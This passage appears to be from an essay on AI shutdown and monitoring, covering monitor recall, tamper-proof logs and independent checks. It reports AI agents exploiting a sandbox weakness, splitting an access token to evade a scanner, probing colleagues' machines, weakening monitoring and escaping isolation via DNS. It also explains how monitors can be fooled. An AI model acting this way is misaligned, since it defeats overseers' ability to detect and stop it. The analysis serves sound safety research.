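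The other designs have different drawbacks. In theory, an indifferent agent works normally until someone presses the button, so it loses little performance, but it neglects the shutdown mechanism. A safely interruptible agent can lose some reward because it ignores how often people stop it. The warehouse robot, for example, averages a reward of 5 outside when it could get 6 indoors.

Deference in the off-switch game can improve performance. In the worked example, waiting for a perfect judge raised the value from 2 to 6. Deference lowers performance when designers make an agent less certain than its evidence warrants so that it will defer more. Suppose the evidence justifies 99% confidence in an action, but the designers have made the agent only 60% sure. It will defer to a judge who errs 5% of the time and average 9.4, whereas acting at once would have averaged 9.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues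 found that the loss grew faster when the robot had more actions to choose from. Their game also leaves out the judge's time, which could be the main drawback of deference for an agent that takes thousands of actions a day.

Thorstad argues more broadly that developers should know how likely an agent is to resist shutdown before they sacrifice much of its output to prevent resistance. Losing half the output of an assistant that stops when asked and cannot alter its own switch would not be worthwhile. A large loss is easier to justify for an agent that can copy itself or rewrite its own code, because a failed shutdown could be much harder to correct. Developers could also limit the loss by using neutral agents only for work in which running longer adds little value.

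## What a monitor has to detect

An agent that accepts being stopped will still run until someone asks it to stop. Conitzer (2026) notes in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that leaving the off switch to people works well only if they can judge when to use it and then act on that judgement. He warns that people may have trouble assessing the system and may not want to give up its benefits. All the designs described so far, from utility indifference to neutral agents, leave the judgement to a person, who depends on what a monitor reports.

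### Bad acts and changed agents

A monitor for aberrant behaviour compares what an agent did with what its task and permissions allow. In the forged email example, the agent changed a supplier's bank details at 10:00 and immediately sent £40,000 to the new account. Simple software could have raised an alarm then, because someone can write a rule for an act like that in advance.

An AI system's agency may change without the system breaking any rule. Suppose an agent schedules maintenance in a factory. In January it plans one day at a time. By June, after an update to its model, it orders spare parts three weeks ahead and gives the most important jobs to engineers who rarely question its plans. The orders are within its budget and the assignments are within its authority, so a monitor that checks actions against rules reports nothing. The agent may have become better at its job, or it may have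 started to pursue a goal other than keeping the machines working.

A monitor has to raise an alarm about the payment within minutes, but it could detect a problem with the maintenance agent by comparing the agent's behaviour each week with its earlier behaviour.

### A causal definition of an agent

To detect a change in agency, a monitor needs a definition of agency. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes one based on cause and effect. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit counts as an agent because it would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to block a pipe does not count, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

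Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3.

A mouse that always goes right might be looking for cheese or might just have a habit, and watching it for longer would not show which. An experimenter can find out by putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time and giving the mouse enough trials to notice. If it switches to going left, it was adapting to where the cheese is. The experimenter can also change how icy the floor is. If the mouse slips to the opposite side three times in four, it should aim away from the square it wants to reach.

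The method can also separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it uses as a means. The experimenter makes the chance of cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up, and then changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer adapts, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat as an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if its actions had different effects. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. They do count the thermostat together with its designers, who would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, the same way, because the policy is frozen once training ends and only retraining would adapt it to a world that works differently.

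Language models' weights are usually frozen too, but a model can respond to new information in its prompt, so it may adapt to some changes without retraining and to others only through retraining. Its agency could change through another round of training, or through a longer memory, better tools or new instructions while the weights stay the same. An operator who tests only after retraining would miss changes that didn't come from training.

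### Comparing an agent with its earlier self

The definition only determines whether something is an agent, but it suggests a way to measure how much an agent has changed, by running the same experiments on two dates and comparing the results.

The operator could put a copy of the maintenance agent in a simulated factory and vary the consequences of its choices. To test how far ahead the agent plans, the operator makes a missing part cause a breakdown after one day, one week or three weeks, and records the longest delay at which the breakdown still affects what the agent orders today. If the longest delay is one day for the January copy and three weeks for the June copy, the operator has measured a change in agency without waiting for the agent to do something bad. To test what the agent pursues, the operator changes the simulation so that closing repair jobs no longer helps keep the machines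 running. If the agent still closes jobs, its goal is probably to close them.

Such experiments work only if the operator can measure and set each factor and the agent has a way to learn about the change. The operator's list must also include the factor the agent pursues, or something on the path to it. Kenton and colleagues show that if the true goal is missing, their method can label one of its causes as the goal. An agent that pursued the factory manager's approval might then appear to pursue closed jobs, because closed jobs are what the manager sees. Ruling out false positives requires further assumptions, including that every agent always responds in the best possible way, which no current language model does.

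A monitor also has to distinguish a model's planning and goals from its ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its abilities. The method first tests the model on subtasks to estimate what it can do, then checks whether it uses those abilities in a larger task. A model might be able to improve an estimate by taking repeated measurements, yet take only one. If it later starts taking twenty, its score will rise even though its abilities have not changed. An operator who saw only the final score could mistake greater persistence for greater skill, and so miss the change they would want to know about.

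Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese or just relief from hunger. Each description may fit the mouse's behaviour equally well, and a more detailed one is always available. If there is no cheese, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any other, so an observer can't tell from its behaviour whether the mouse wants some. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a chosen formal model fits a system.

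Monitoring can still work despite that conclusion, because an operator needs to know whether an agent has changed, and a thermometer with an arbitrary zero still shows that a room has warmed. The choice of model does matter when the model leaves out what changed, as with the manager's approval. Rajcic and Søgaard raise a separate objection that is more serious in practice. When two mice respond to each other, working out what either is pursuing requires working out what each believes about the other, and the calculation quickly becomes too large. Many companies run agents in groups, so testing each one alone may miss a change that appears only when they work together.

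Researchers have also begun to combine behavioural experiments with evidence from inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) changes an agent's environment in controlled ways, gives the agent tasks with several goals, and examines its internal representations as well as its actions. Rajcic and Søgaard think internal measures avoid some of the problems with behavioural measures but still depend on the examples of goal-directed systems used to train them.

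### What the available signals show

An agent's actions and tool calls are the most direct evidence of aberrant behaviour. They show what the agent did, such as opening a file or sending a payment, and software can often block an action before it takes effect. They rarely show why the agent acted, and a harmful plan can consist entirely of permitted steps.

Logs kept separately from the agent's transcript can fill some of the gaps. The transcript might mention only a software test while the network log shows a connection to an unknown server. But these logs contain only what someone chose to record, and they give even less evidence of the agent's purpose than the transcript does. They can reveal a change in agency only indirectly, for instance if the agent's sessions grow longer or it starts using services it never needed before.

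Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can reveal a plan before the model takes any harmful step. It is also the only signal that may state a goal in plain words. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But the text does not represent all of the model's computation, as *Monitoring Monitorability* cautions, so a model may act on something it never writes down. The signal may also be getting weaker. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. In a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the company expects that similar declines in future models would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misaligned behaviour.

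Monitors can also read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier. In its simplest form it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here the h values are activations, and developers set the weights w and the constant b by training the probe on labelled examples. If the score passes a threshold, the probe raises an alarm. This takes very little computation and can work even when the model writes nothing suspicious. However, the probe has learned only what distinguished its training examples. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of recent research, describes probes designed to detect people misusing AI models. Anthropic developed its probes to detect misuse involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and Google DeepMind developed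 its probes to detect misuse for cyberattacks. Neither system addressed models that misbehave on their own, so their success is only weak evidence that probes can detect a change in agency.

Capability tests measure how much a system can do unaided, which is one part of agency. They can justify a review before the system does anything wrong, but they don't show what it will choose to do. Behavioural tests are meant to show that, but according to OpenAI, models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results.

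All of these signals also depend on the agent not interfering with the monitor. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that two OpenAI agents weakened parts of a monitoring system in October 2026.

### The pause of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened when the company gave some of its staff a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model, which had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, behaved in ways that the company's evaluations had not covered.

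In one case, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The user had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, and posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they hit the same barrier.

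In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its request because it contained an access token, a code that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when the program ran, so the scanner never received the whole token. The model stated plainly in its comments and written reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

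OpenAI paused access to the model. The failure on GitHub was mainly one of persistence, which the company's evaluations had been too short to reveal. In the token case, checking one action at a time was not enough, because writing half a token to a file looks harmless, and so does joining two pieces of text. The company added a monitor that reads everything the agent has done so far and looks for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI also built new evaluations from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer.

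It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. It gives three examples:

- The model started a second coding agent with a setting that skips the usual permission checks, though it didn't need that setting.
- After noticing that a machine had disappeared, it logged into others belonging to the same user and tried to get into colleagues' machines, without a good reason.
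- When its commands froze, it issued one that would have ended every process it had permission to end. The command timed out before it ran.

These misses look less reassuring if the monitor is meant to detect a change in agency. The third did no damage only because it timed out, and an agent exploring colleagues' machines for no good reason is the kind of indirect sign such a monitor needs to catch. The test also favoured the new safeguards, because OpenAI had designed them in response to the same failures. The company gives no detection rate, and the model did not always repeat its misbehaviour in the replays. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access. This is more useful evidence, but it covers only circumvention that someone noticed.

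In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the pause but warns that a company that keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". That danger is real if each patch suppresses one visible symptom. Reading whole trajectories is a better response than banning token splitting would have been, because it can also catch other ways of getting past a scanner.

### OpenAI's monitoring system

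After the Hugging Face incident, the company extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on internal use of its leading models and on its most advanced training runs. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the incident began in cybersecurity evaluations where the monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running. A monitor's recall, the share of dangerous cases in which it raises an alarm, is zero where it is switched off. If monitoring covers 80% of the dangerous runs and catches 90% of those, it catches 72% overall.

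OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 18 August, describes the expanded system. It works in stages:

1. Activation classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces.
2. When they find something suspicious, they pass the case to automated investigators, and harder cases go to investigators that use more computing power. These examine the agent's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards.
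3. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can clear it within 30 minutes.

The company requires this whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, the company also requires it for all other tool use.

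OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, inference being the computation a model does when it produces text. The figure varies widely between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not say what share of its total computing it monitors. If the share were 30%, monitoring would add 6% to the total. This safety tax differs from the one Thorstad describes because it increases the compute needed for the agent's work without reducing what the agent can achieve.

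NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the four layers the system had by the time OpenAI published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* on 29 October 2026. Probes come first, and OpenAI tunes them to catch as many cases as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to check the evidence. For sensitive work, a further investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other outside records. The most advanced training runs and the company's internal coding traffic go straight to the reviewer.

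OpenAI ran the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident through this system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of the result, and OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it improved its monitors. A real case from September is stronger evidence. During a training run, a model used DNS queries, the requests computers send to look up internet addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. Both cases involved aberrant behaviour in which an agent crossed a clear boundary. Neither shows that the system would notice an agent whose goals had changed while it stayed inside its sandbox.

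### Few dangerous runs among many harmless ones

Dangerous behaviour is rare compared with ordinary work, so even an accurate monitor's alarms are hard to interpret. As an invented example, suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a day, of which 10 are dangerous. Its monitor flags 90% of the dangerous runs (its recall) and 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false alarm rate).

The monitor catches 9 of the 10 dangerous runs. It also raises an alarm in about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. Of roughly 1,009 alarms, only 9 are real, or 0.9%. In general:

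share of alarms that are real = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Here *r* is the recall, *f* is the false alarm rate and *b* is the share of runs that are dangerous. If each alarm took half an hour to check, the company would need about 63 people working eight-hour days, and nearly all the runs they checked would be harmless.

The table shows what several changes would do, each made on its own.

| Change | Real alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share that are real | Dangerous runs missed |
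|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 1 |
| Recall rises to 100% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 0 |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8.3% | 1 |
| Monitor only the 50,000 riskiest runs, which include 8 of the dangerous ones | 7.2 | 50 | 12.6% | 2.8 |
| Add a second check that keeps 90% of real alarms and 2% of false ones | 8.1 | 20 | 28.8% | 1.9 |

Better recall hardly affects the share of alarms that are real, because the false alarms come from the huge number of harmless runs. Cutting the false alarm rate or adding a second check helps much more. The second check reduces the work to about 28 alarms a day, or 14 hours of checking. OpenAI uses layers for this reason. Most of the first layer's alarms can be false if software handles the next step, but a dangerous run it misses may never reach the better investigators. The last two changes in the table reduce the staff's work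 by letting more dangerous runs go unnoticed.

The calculation also depends on how often the monitor checks. A classifier that checks every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. If the false alarm rate is one in a million per token and errors are independent, a run of 100,000 tokens has a nearly 10% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance rises with the length of the run, so developers may have to design the monitor to combine scores from many tokens before raising an alarm.

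### Failures nobody has imagined

A developer can count false alarms by checking the alarms it receives. Recall, the share of dangerous runs that the monitor catches, is harder to measure because the developer needs to know the total number of dangerous runs, including those nobody noticed.

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, but such tests measure recall only for the kinds of failure they contain. Suppose a monitor catches 180 of 200 simulated attacks, a recall of 90%. If half of the dangerous runs in real use are of a kind the tests leave out, and the monitor catches only 10% of those, its true recall is 50%, though the test results would still show 90%.

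Checking runs that raised no alarm can help find dangerous ones the monitor missed. Diario TI reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the traffic its probes don't flag to the next layer, because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. In the invented example, a 5% sample would contain about 50,000 runs a day. The monitor misses one dangerous run a day, so the sample would include a missed run about once every 20 days.

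A clean sample does not rule out missed cases. If the company checked 50,000 runs in a day and found none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 50,000, using the usual 95% confidence limit. At a million runs a day, that would allow about 60 missed cases a day. Twenty clean days would lower the limit to about three a day. These limits assume that the reviewer would recognise a dangerous run on reading it. A reviewer with the same blind spot as the probes would pass every dangerous run of that kind as harmless.

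Conitzer makes a similar point about tripwires, monitors that shut a system down when they detect a dangerous thought or action. Designers can't always tell in advance which signs matter or how to find them, and a system that tries to stay hidden makes this harder. The problem is worse for changes in agency, because developers have few agreed cases for testing a monitor. They can create some by training a model to pursue a different goal, then check whether the monitor detects the change, but this measures recall only for changes they already know how to produce.

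## Protecting the monitor from distortion

Planted cases and random samples measure a monitor's recall only if the agent does not interfere with the monitor. That assumption is reasonable for an agent that makes mistakes, but an agent with a reason to avoid being stopped also has a reason to change the monitor's inputs.

A monitor can lose its ability to detect concealment with little change in its overall recall, the share of dangerous runs it catches. Suppose a company's agents have 1,000 dangerous runs in a year. In 980 of them the agent blunders, and in the other 20 it tries to conceal what it is doing. The monitor catches 95% of the blunders and 10% of the concealed runs, or 933 in all, so its recall is 93.3%. If it stopped catching any concealed runs, its recall would fall only to 93.1%. Few developers would notice the change, even though a company needs a shutdown mechanism most for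 the concealed runs.

Under the ideal of incorruptible monitoring, neither the watched system nor anyone with an interest in the outcome can distort the monitor's reports. Distortion can create false alarms as well as hide problems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that includes an international off switch, lists two threats to the switch's own infrastructure: human hackers, and a misaligned AI that uses it to shut off other AI systems.

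### Where the requirement comes from

No single paper appears to have introduced the requirement under that name. In their 2015 paper on corrigibility, Soares and colleagues set out an early, related requirement that agents not deceive their programmers and that they tend to repair broken safety measures. Thorstad treats both conditions as part of the original, broad shutdown problem. Narrower versions of the problem keep some of this protection. For example, both Thornley and Thorstad rule out preventing shutdown requests, which an agent would be doing if it falsified its logs so that nobody asked it to stop.

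These conditions protect the monitor only if the agent is well disposed. Researchers have since looked for protection that doesn't depend on the agent. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) calls for "incorruptible interventions", which enforce a shutdown without going through the agent's reasoning. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says it is a significant challenge to verify that emergency mechanisms can withstand human error and exploitation by increasingly capable AI.

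Both of these concern responding to an emergency more than detecting it. The argument for holding the monitor to the same standard is that a cut-off the agent cannot tamper with will go unused if the agent can stop the monitor from raising an alarm.

### Records that the system can alter

Most monitors read records, and an agent may be able to edit those records. If the agent that paid the forged invoice had permission to edit its log, it could remove the line showing that it had changed the supplier's bank details, and the payment would look ordinary to a monitor that read the log afterwards.

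The basic safeguard is to send each record immediately to a machine for which the agent has no credentials. A cryptographic hash adds a way to detect later changes. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a different one. CSET's *AI Verification* describes hashing the software of an AI system after an inspection, so that inspectors can tell whether anyone has changed it since. Applied to a log, each fingerprint can include the one before:

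fingerprint of record n = H(fingerprint of record n − 1, record n)

If someone alters record 40, the fingerprints of record 40 and every later record no longer match. An auditor who had stored fingerprint 100 somewhere else would detect the change.

The fingerprints protect a record only after it has been written. If the agent controls the program that writes the log, it can make the program record something false, and the fingerprints will still match. They also don't protect against someone who controls both the log and the auditor's copy.

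Separation therefore has to extend to the machines that collect the evidence. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI redesigned its research networks so that taking over one workload or supporting service would not by itself give unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks. Under the same principle, the monitor would sit behind its own boundary. OpenAI says that the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in August 2026 many workloads involving its Astra model were still waiting to move to the new environment.

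Someone also has to maintain the separate machines, and AI increasingly does that work. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations, and that the company itself identified this as a risk. Requiring two people to approve changes would help. Anthropic already requires a second employee to approve access to model weights and other sensitive resources. If it applied that rule to a monitor's settings, an agent working through one employee's account could not switch the monitor off alone.

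### A small verified shutdown module

Separate machines still run complicated software, which may contain errors. The small shutdown module that Carey recommends is meant to work even if the programmers made large errors elsewhere.

Smaller modules are easier to verify because verification has to cover every case. An engineer can test a module with ten on-off inputs by trying all 1,024 combinations. A module with 100 inputs has about 10³⁰ combinations, so the engineer needs a mathematical proof, and proofs become harder as the code grows. Nobody can verify a large language model in this way.

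Carey sets three requirements for an agent with such a module:

- The module watches for shutdown commands and can override the agent's actions.
- The agent has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
- The agent has some small incentive to keep it.

All three should hold even if the agent has the wrong goal, beliefs or list of available actions. The small incentive is meant to outweigh trivial benefits, such as spare parts, that would lead an exactly indifferent agent to avoid its switch.

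Checking the module's code can show only that the first requirement is met. The other two concern the agent, which nobody can verify. Carey thinks it quite feasible to describe, in the theory he uses, a system that meets all three, but he doesn't construct one.

The module also reacts only to a command. It can carry an alarm to the cut-off without involving the agent, which protects that part of the path from distortion, but it cannot determine whether an alarm should have been raised. To do that, it would need a rule short enough to verify. Engineers can write such a rule to detect connections to a forbidden address, but not to detect pursuit of the wrong goal.

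### Monitors that share the system's flaws

A monitor beyond the agent's reach can still fail because it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Carey gives an example based on a safeguard other researchers had proposed. A machine begins by doing whatever a person tells it. After a set number of steps, it checks how well its model of the person has predicted their choices. It then starts acting on its own judgement if the predictions were accurate, and otherwise defers to the person permanently.

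Suppose the person always chooses a good action over a bad one, but a programming error makes the machine treat the two as a single action. The machine's predictions then always match the person's recorded choice, so it passes the check with a perfect score. When it starts acting alone, it always performs the bad action. The check fails because it relies on the same faulty categories as the behaviour it is checking. If the good action were shutting down, the machine could ignore shutdown instructions forever.

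Language models that monitor other language models may have a similar weakness. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, the main monitor of its internal coding work was the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's chief reasons for trusting the older model as an evaluator are dozens of hours of human review of its outputs and its consistent behaviour in real use. The company also argues that the two models are similar enough for experience with one to inform expectations about the other. But that similarity makes the monitor less independent. If both models learned to treat some harmful act as normal, the older one would approve it.

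Using another developer's model would remove some of the overlap but might not remove all of it, since developers train on much of the same public text. A company also may not want to send its internal work to a competitor. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* discusses a more radical alternative, a verifier that predicts the consequences of an action but has no goals of its own. It would have no motive to help the agent, but it could still be wrong, particularly if its information came from the agent.

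### Training that rewards looking harmless

Developers can distort a monitor without meaning to. Suppose they penalise a model during training whenever the monitor finds a bad intention in the model's written reasoning. Training may remove the intention, or it may only teach the model to stop writing it down, because either change avoids the penalty.

A drop in the number of alarms doesn't show whether training has reduced bad behavior or only hidden it from the monitor. Suppose a monitor with 80% recall raises 100 correct alarms before the training, which implies 125 bad runs, and 50 afterwards. There are now about 63 bad runs if its recall is still 80%, but still 125 if its recall has fallen to 40%.

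Developers usually protect the monitor by basing rewards on what the model does and using its reasoning only for monitoring. But this separation is hard to maintain. The same network produces the reasoning and the final answer, so rewarding harmless-looking answers may change how the model reasons. Developers who adjust the training each time the monitor finds a problem, and stop when it no longer finds any, are also using the reasoning as a kind of reward, though a slower and weaker one. They can limit the damage by keeping some monitors and test cases entirely out of these adjustments.

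The safeguard also doesn't help if the model's design leaves less reasoning in writing. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass the model's internal state through the same layers several times before it writes anything. Several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because they feared other companies would adopt the method and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for how readable reasoning should be.

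Reasoning is worth protecting in this way because it can reveal so much, but a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called it a "fragile" mechanism, according to Gizmodo. The conclusions of Anthropic's risk report for Opus 4.6 also depend on readable reasoning. The report lists developments that would cast doubt on those conclusions, including a competitive model that does dramatically more of its reasoning outside text that people can understand.

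### People who lose when the alarm sounds

Even a correct alarm takes up somebody's time or money, and the people affected often control the monitor. Suppose a team can set its monitor to catch 90% of dangerous runs with 1,000 false alarms a day, or 60% with 100. If each false alarm delays a colleague by half an hour, the less sensitive setting saves 450 hours of work a day. Everyone notices the saved hours but not the additional dangerous runs that the monitor misses, so the team could choose the weaker setting without meaning to conceal anything.

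Attention declines in much the same way. At Anthropic, the coding agent usually has to ask its user before running a command that is not on an approved list. Anthropic found this check weak, probably because users almost never see anything malicious and so become less careful. Most users also let the agent make code changes and run simple commands without asking.

Outside evaluators have less to lose from an alarm, but they need to see the evidence. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators a legal right to see the evidence on which a stop would rest. Current arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic asked an internal stress-testing team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to review its first trial of a sabotage risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4, and published both reviews (Anthropic, 2025).

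METR then reviewed the report on Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak (METR, 2026). Anthropic revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version too. METR (2026) still directs readers to its review of the original, which a company choosing what to publish might not have done.

Evaluators have since gained wider access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR also told readers whether the companies' redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions.

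Such reviews can establish whether a monitor deserves trust, but they are too slow to serve as alarms. An agent can do damage in minutes, and METR published its reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November. Evaluators placed inside the companies could notice problems sooner. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in September 2026, and Perez notes that OpenAI committed to the same arrangement. Even then, an evaluator who depends on a company for access may hesitate to anger it, which is the main argument for making access a legal right.

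### Who checks the monitor?

Every safeguard so far adds another person or program that could fail. If one AI model watches an agent and a second watches the first, someone may reasonably ask what watches the second.

Companies already rely on long chains of this kind. At Anthropic, when the company assessed Opus 4.6, the chain had four links:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 examined at least 10% of the code edits and commands that the coding agent produced for more than 90% of employees. It also looked back over the rest of the session each time, so it covered a larger share of the agent's actions. It raised around 10,000 flags a week.
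2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 removed common kinds of false alarm.
3. A tool built on the same model summarised what remained.
4. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

Twenty transcripts amount to one in 500 of the original flags. For nearly everything else, the researcher relied on what Claude models had selected and summarised in three steps. This makes the work manageable, but a real alarm has to get through every step. Anthropic tested the first step but not the second. If the filter in the second step wrongly removed one real alarm in five, a recall of 91% after the first step would fall to 73%.

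Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) warns that automating oversight already makes it harder for AI companies to understand whether and how that oversight works. It names the safety of AI systems that oversee other AI systems as a research priority. The problem will probably become more pressing, since OpenAI expects models to soon do most security work, including defending against other models.

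The regress can end at any checker that people can check in another way, even if it is no more capable than the one before. A verified module can end one branch because its proof doesn't depend on trusting a model. Planted cases can end another because a person who has inserted a known dangerous run can see whether an alarm arrives without understanding how the monitor works. Outside evaluators can then confirm that the company ran those tests and didn't discard the bad results.

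None of these methods is perfect. Planted cases, for example, work only if the monitor treats them like real ones. But a developer who uses these methods needs checks that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, rather than a flawless final monitor.

### When a second monitor helps

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous runs, and the company responds if either raises an alarm. A run escapes only if both miss it:

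P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A misses)

If two monitors, A and B, each miss 10% of runs and their errors are independent, 1% of runs escape both. If they miss the same runs, 10% escape, as with one monitor. Partial overlap gives a rate in between. For example, if A misses 100 of 1,000 runs and B misses 60 of those 100, 6% escape both.

The gain also depends on how the company combines the alarms. To avoid false alarms, it might respond only when both monitors agree.

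| Arrangement | Dangerous runs missed if errors are independent | Dangerous runs missed if both fail on the same cases |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 10% |
| Respond if either raises an alarm | 1% | 10% |
| Respond only if both raise an alarm | 19% | 10% |

Independent errors help catch real problems when an alarm from either of two monitors is enough to trigger a response, but they hurt when both must raise an alarm, because a miss by either monitor then blocks the response. Requiring both does save work by reducing false alarms. If each monitor independently flags 0.1% of a million harmless runs, responding to either produces about 2,000 false alarms, while requiring both produces about one.

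Adding more monitors of the same kind soon stops helping. Suppose 6% of dangerous runs fall into a blind spot that every monitor shares, and the monitors' other misses are independent. Two monitors that each miss 10% overall would together miss about 6.2%. A third would bring this to just over 6%, and adding more could never bring it below 6%.

A weaker monitor can therefore be the better addition, and a company that compares monitors by their individual scores may choose the wrong one. If the first monitor misses 10% of dangerous runs, adding a second that misses the same runs still leaves 10% undetected, while adding one that misses 40%, but independently of the first, leaves only 4%.

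Developers can estimate how much two monitors' failures overlap by planting 1,000 known cases and counting how many both miss. Around 10 shared misses would be consistent with independent failures, while 60 would point to a shared flaw. The test may underestimate the risk from an agent that understands the monitors, since it could concentrate on what both miss.

### How reliable current monitors are

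Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 describes what the company calls an early pilot evaluation of the first stage of its monitoring chain. That stage caught 91% of 187 simulated subtle attacks, all 37 attacks in one set from outside researchers, and 98% of 46 in another. It also caught all five real sessions that Anthropic had edited to contain an attack, but with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as about 55%.

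Axios attributes much lower figures to the company. In ten trials on each of 40 specially designed attacks, the monitor missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. The appendix that describes Anthropic's test contains no such figures, so they probably come from a different test. If they are right, they are a practical example of a shared blind spot. Running the same monitor again would help with the 12 attacks it caught only sometimes, but would probably do little for the 20 it never caught.

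OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, as Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI bases this largely on tests in which the model was told to avoid detection. It also says that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall.

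The company also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. Astra may well have behaved better, as OpenAI's other alignment tests also suggest. But a monitor that relies on a model's reasoning would also raise fewer flags if the reasoning became less revealing and the behaviour stayed the same. Comparing the models on evidence that neither writes, such as network logs and changes to files, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

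## From alarm to shutdown: who decides, and how fast

After an alarm, someone has to judge whether it justifies a shutdown, and any damage the system is doing can continue in the meantime. The operator needs to know how sure to be before stopping the system, and how long to spend checking.

### How sure an operator has to be

An operator who receives an alarm can make two mistakes. Stopping a harmless system wastes work, at a cost of C. Leaving a dangerous one running leads to a loss, and L is the part of that loss a stop would have avoided, after subtracting whatever the stop itself costs. If *p* is the probability that the system is dangerous, the expected costs are:

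cost of stopping = (1 − p) × C

cost of carrying on = p × L

Stopping is the better choice when carrying on costs more, so when pL > (1 − p)C. This rearranges to:

p > C / (C + L)

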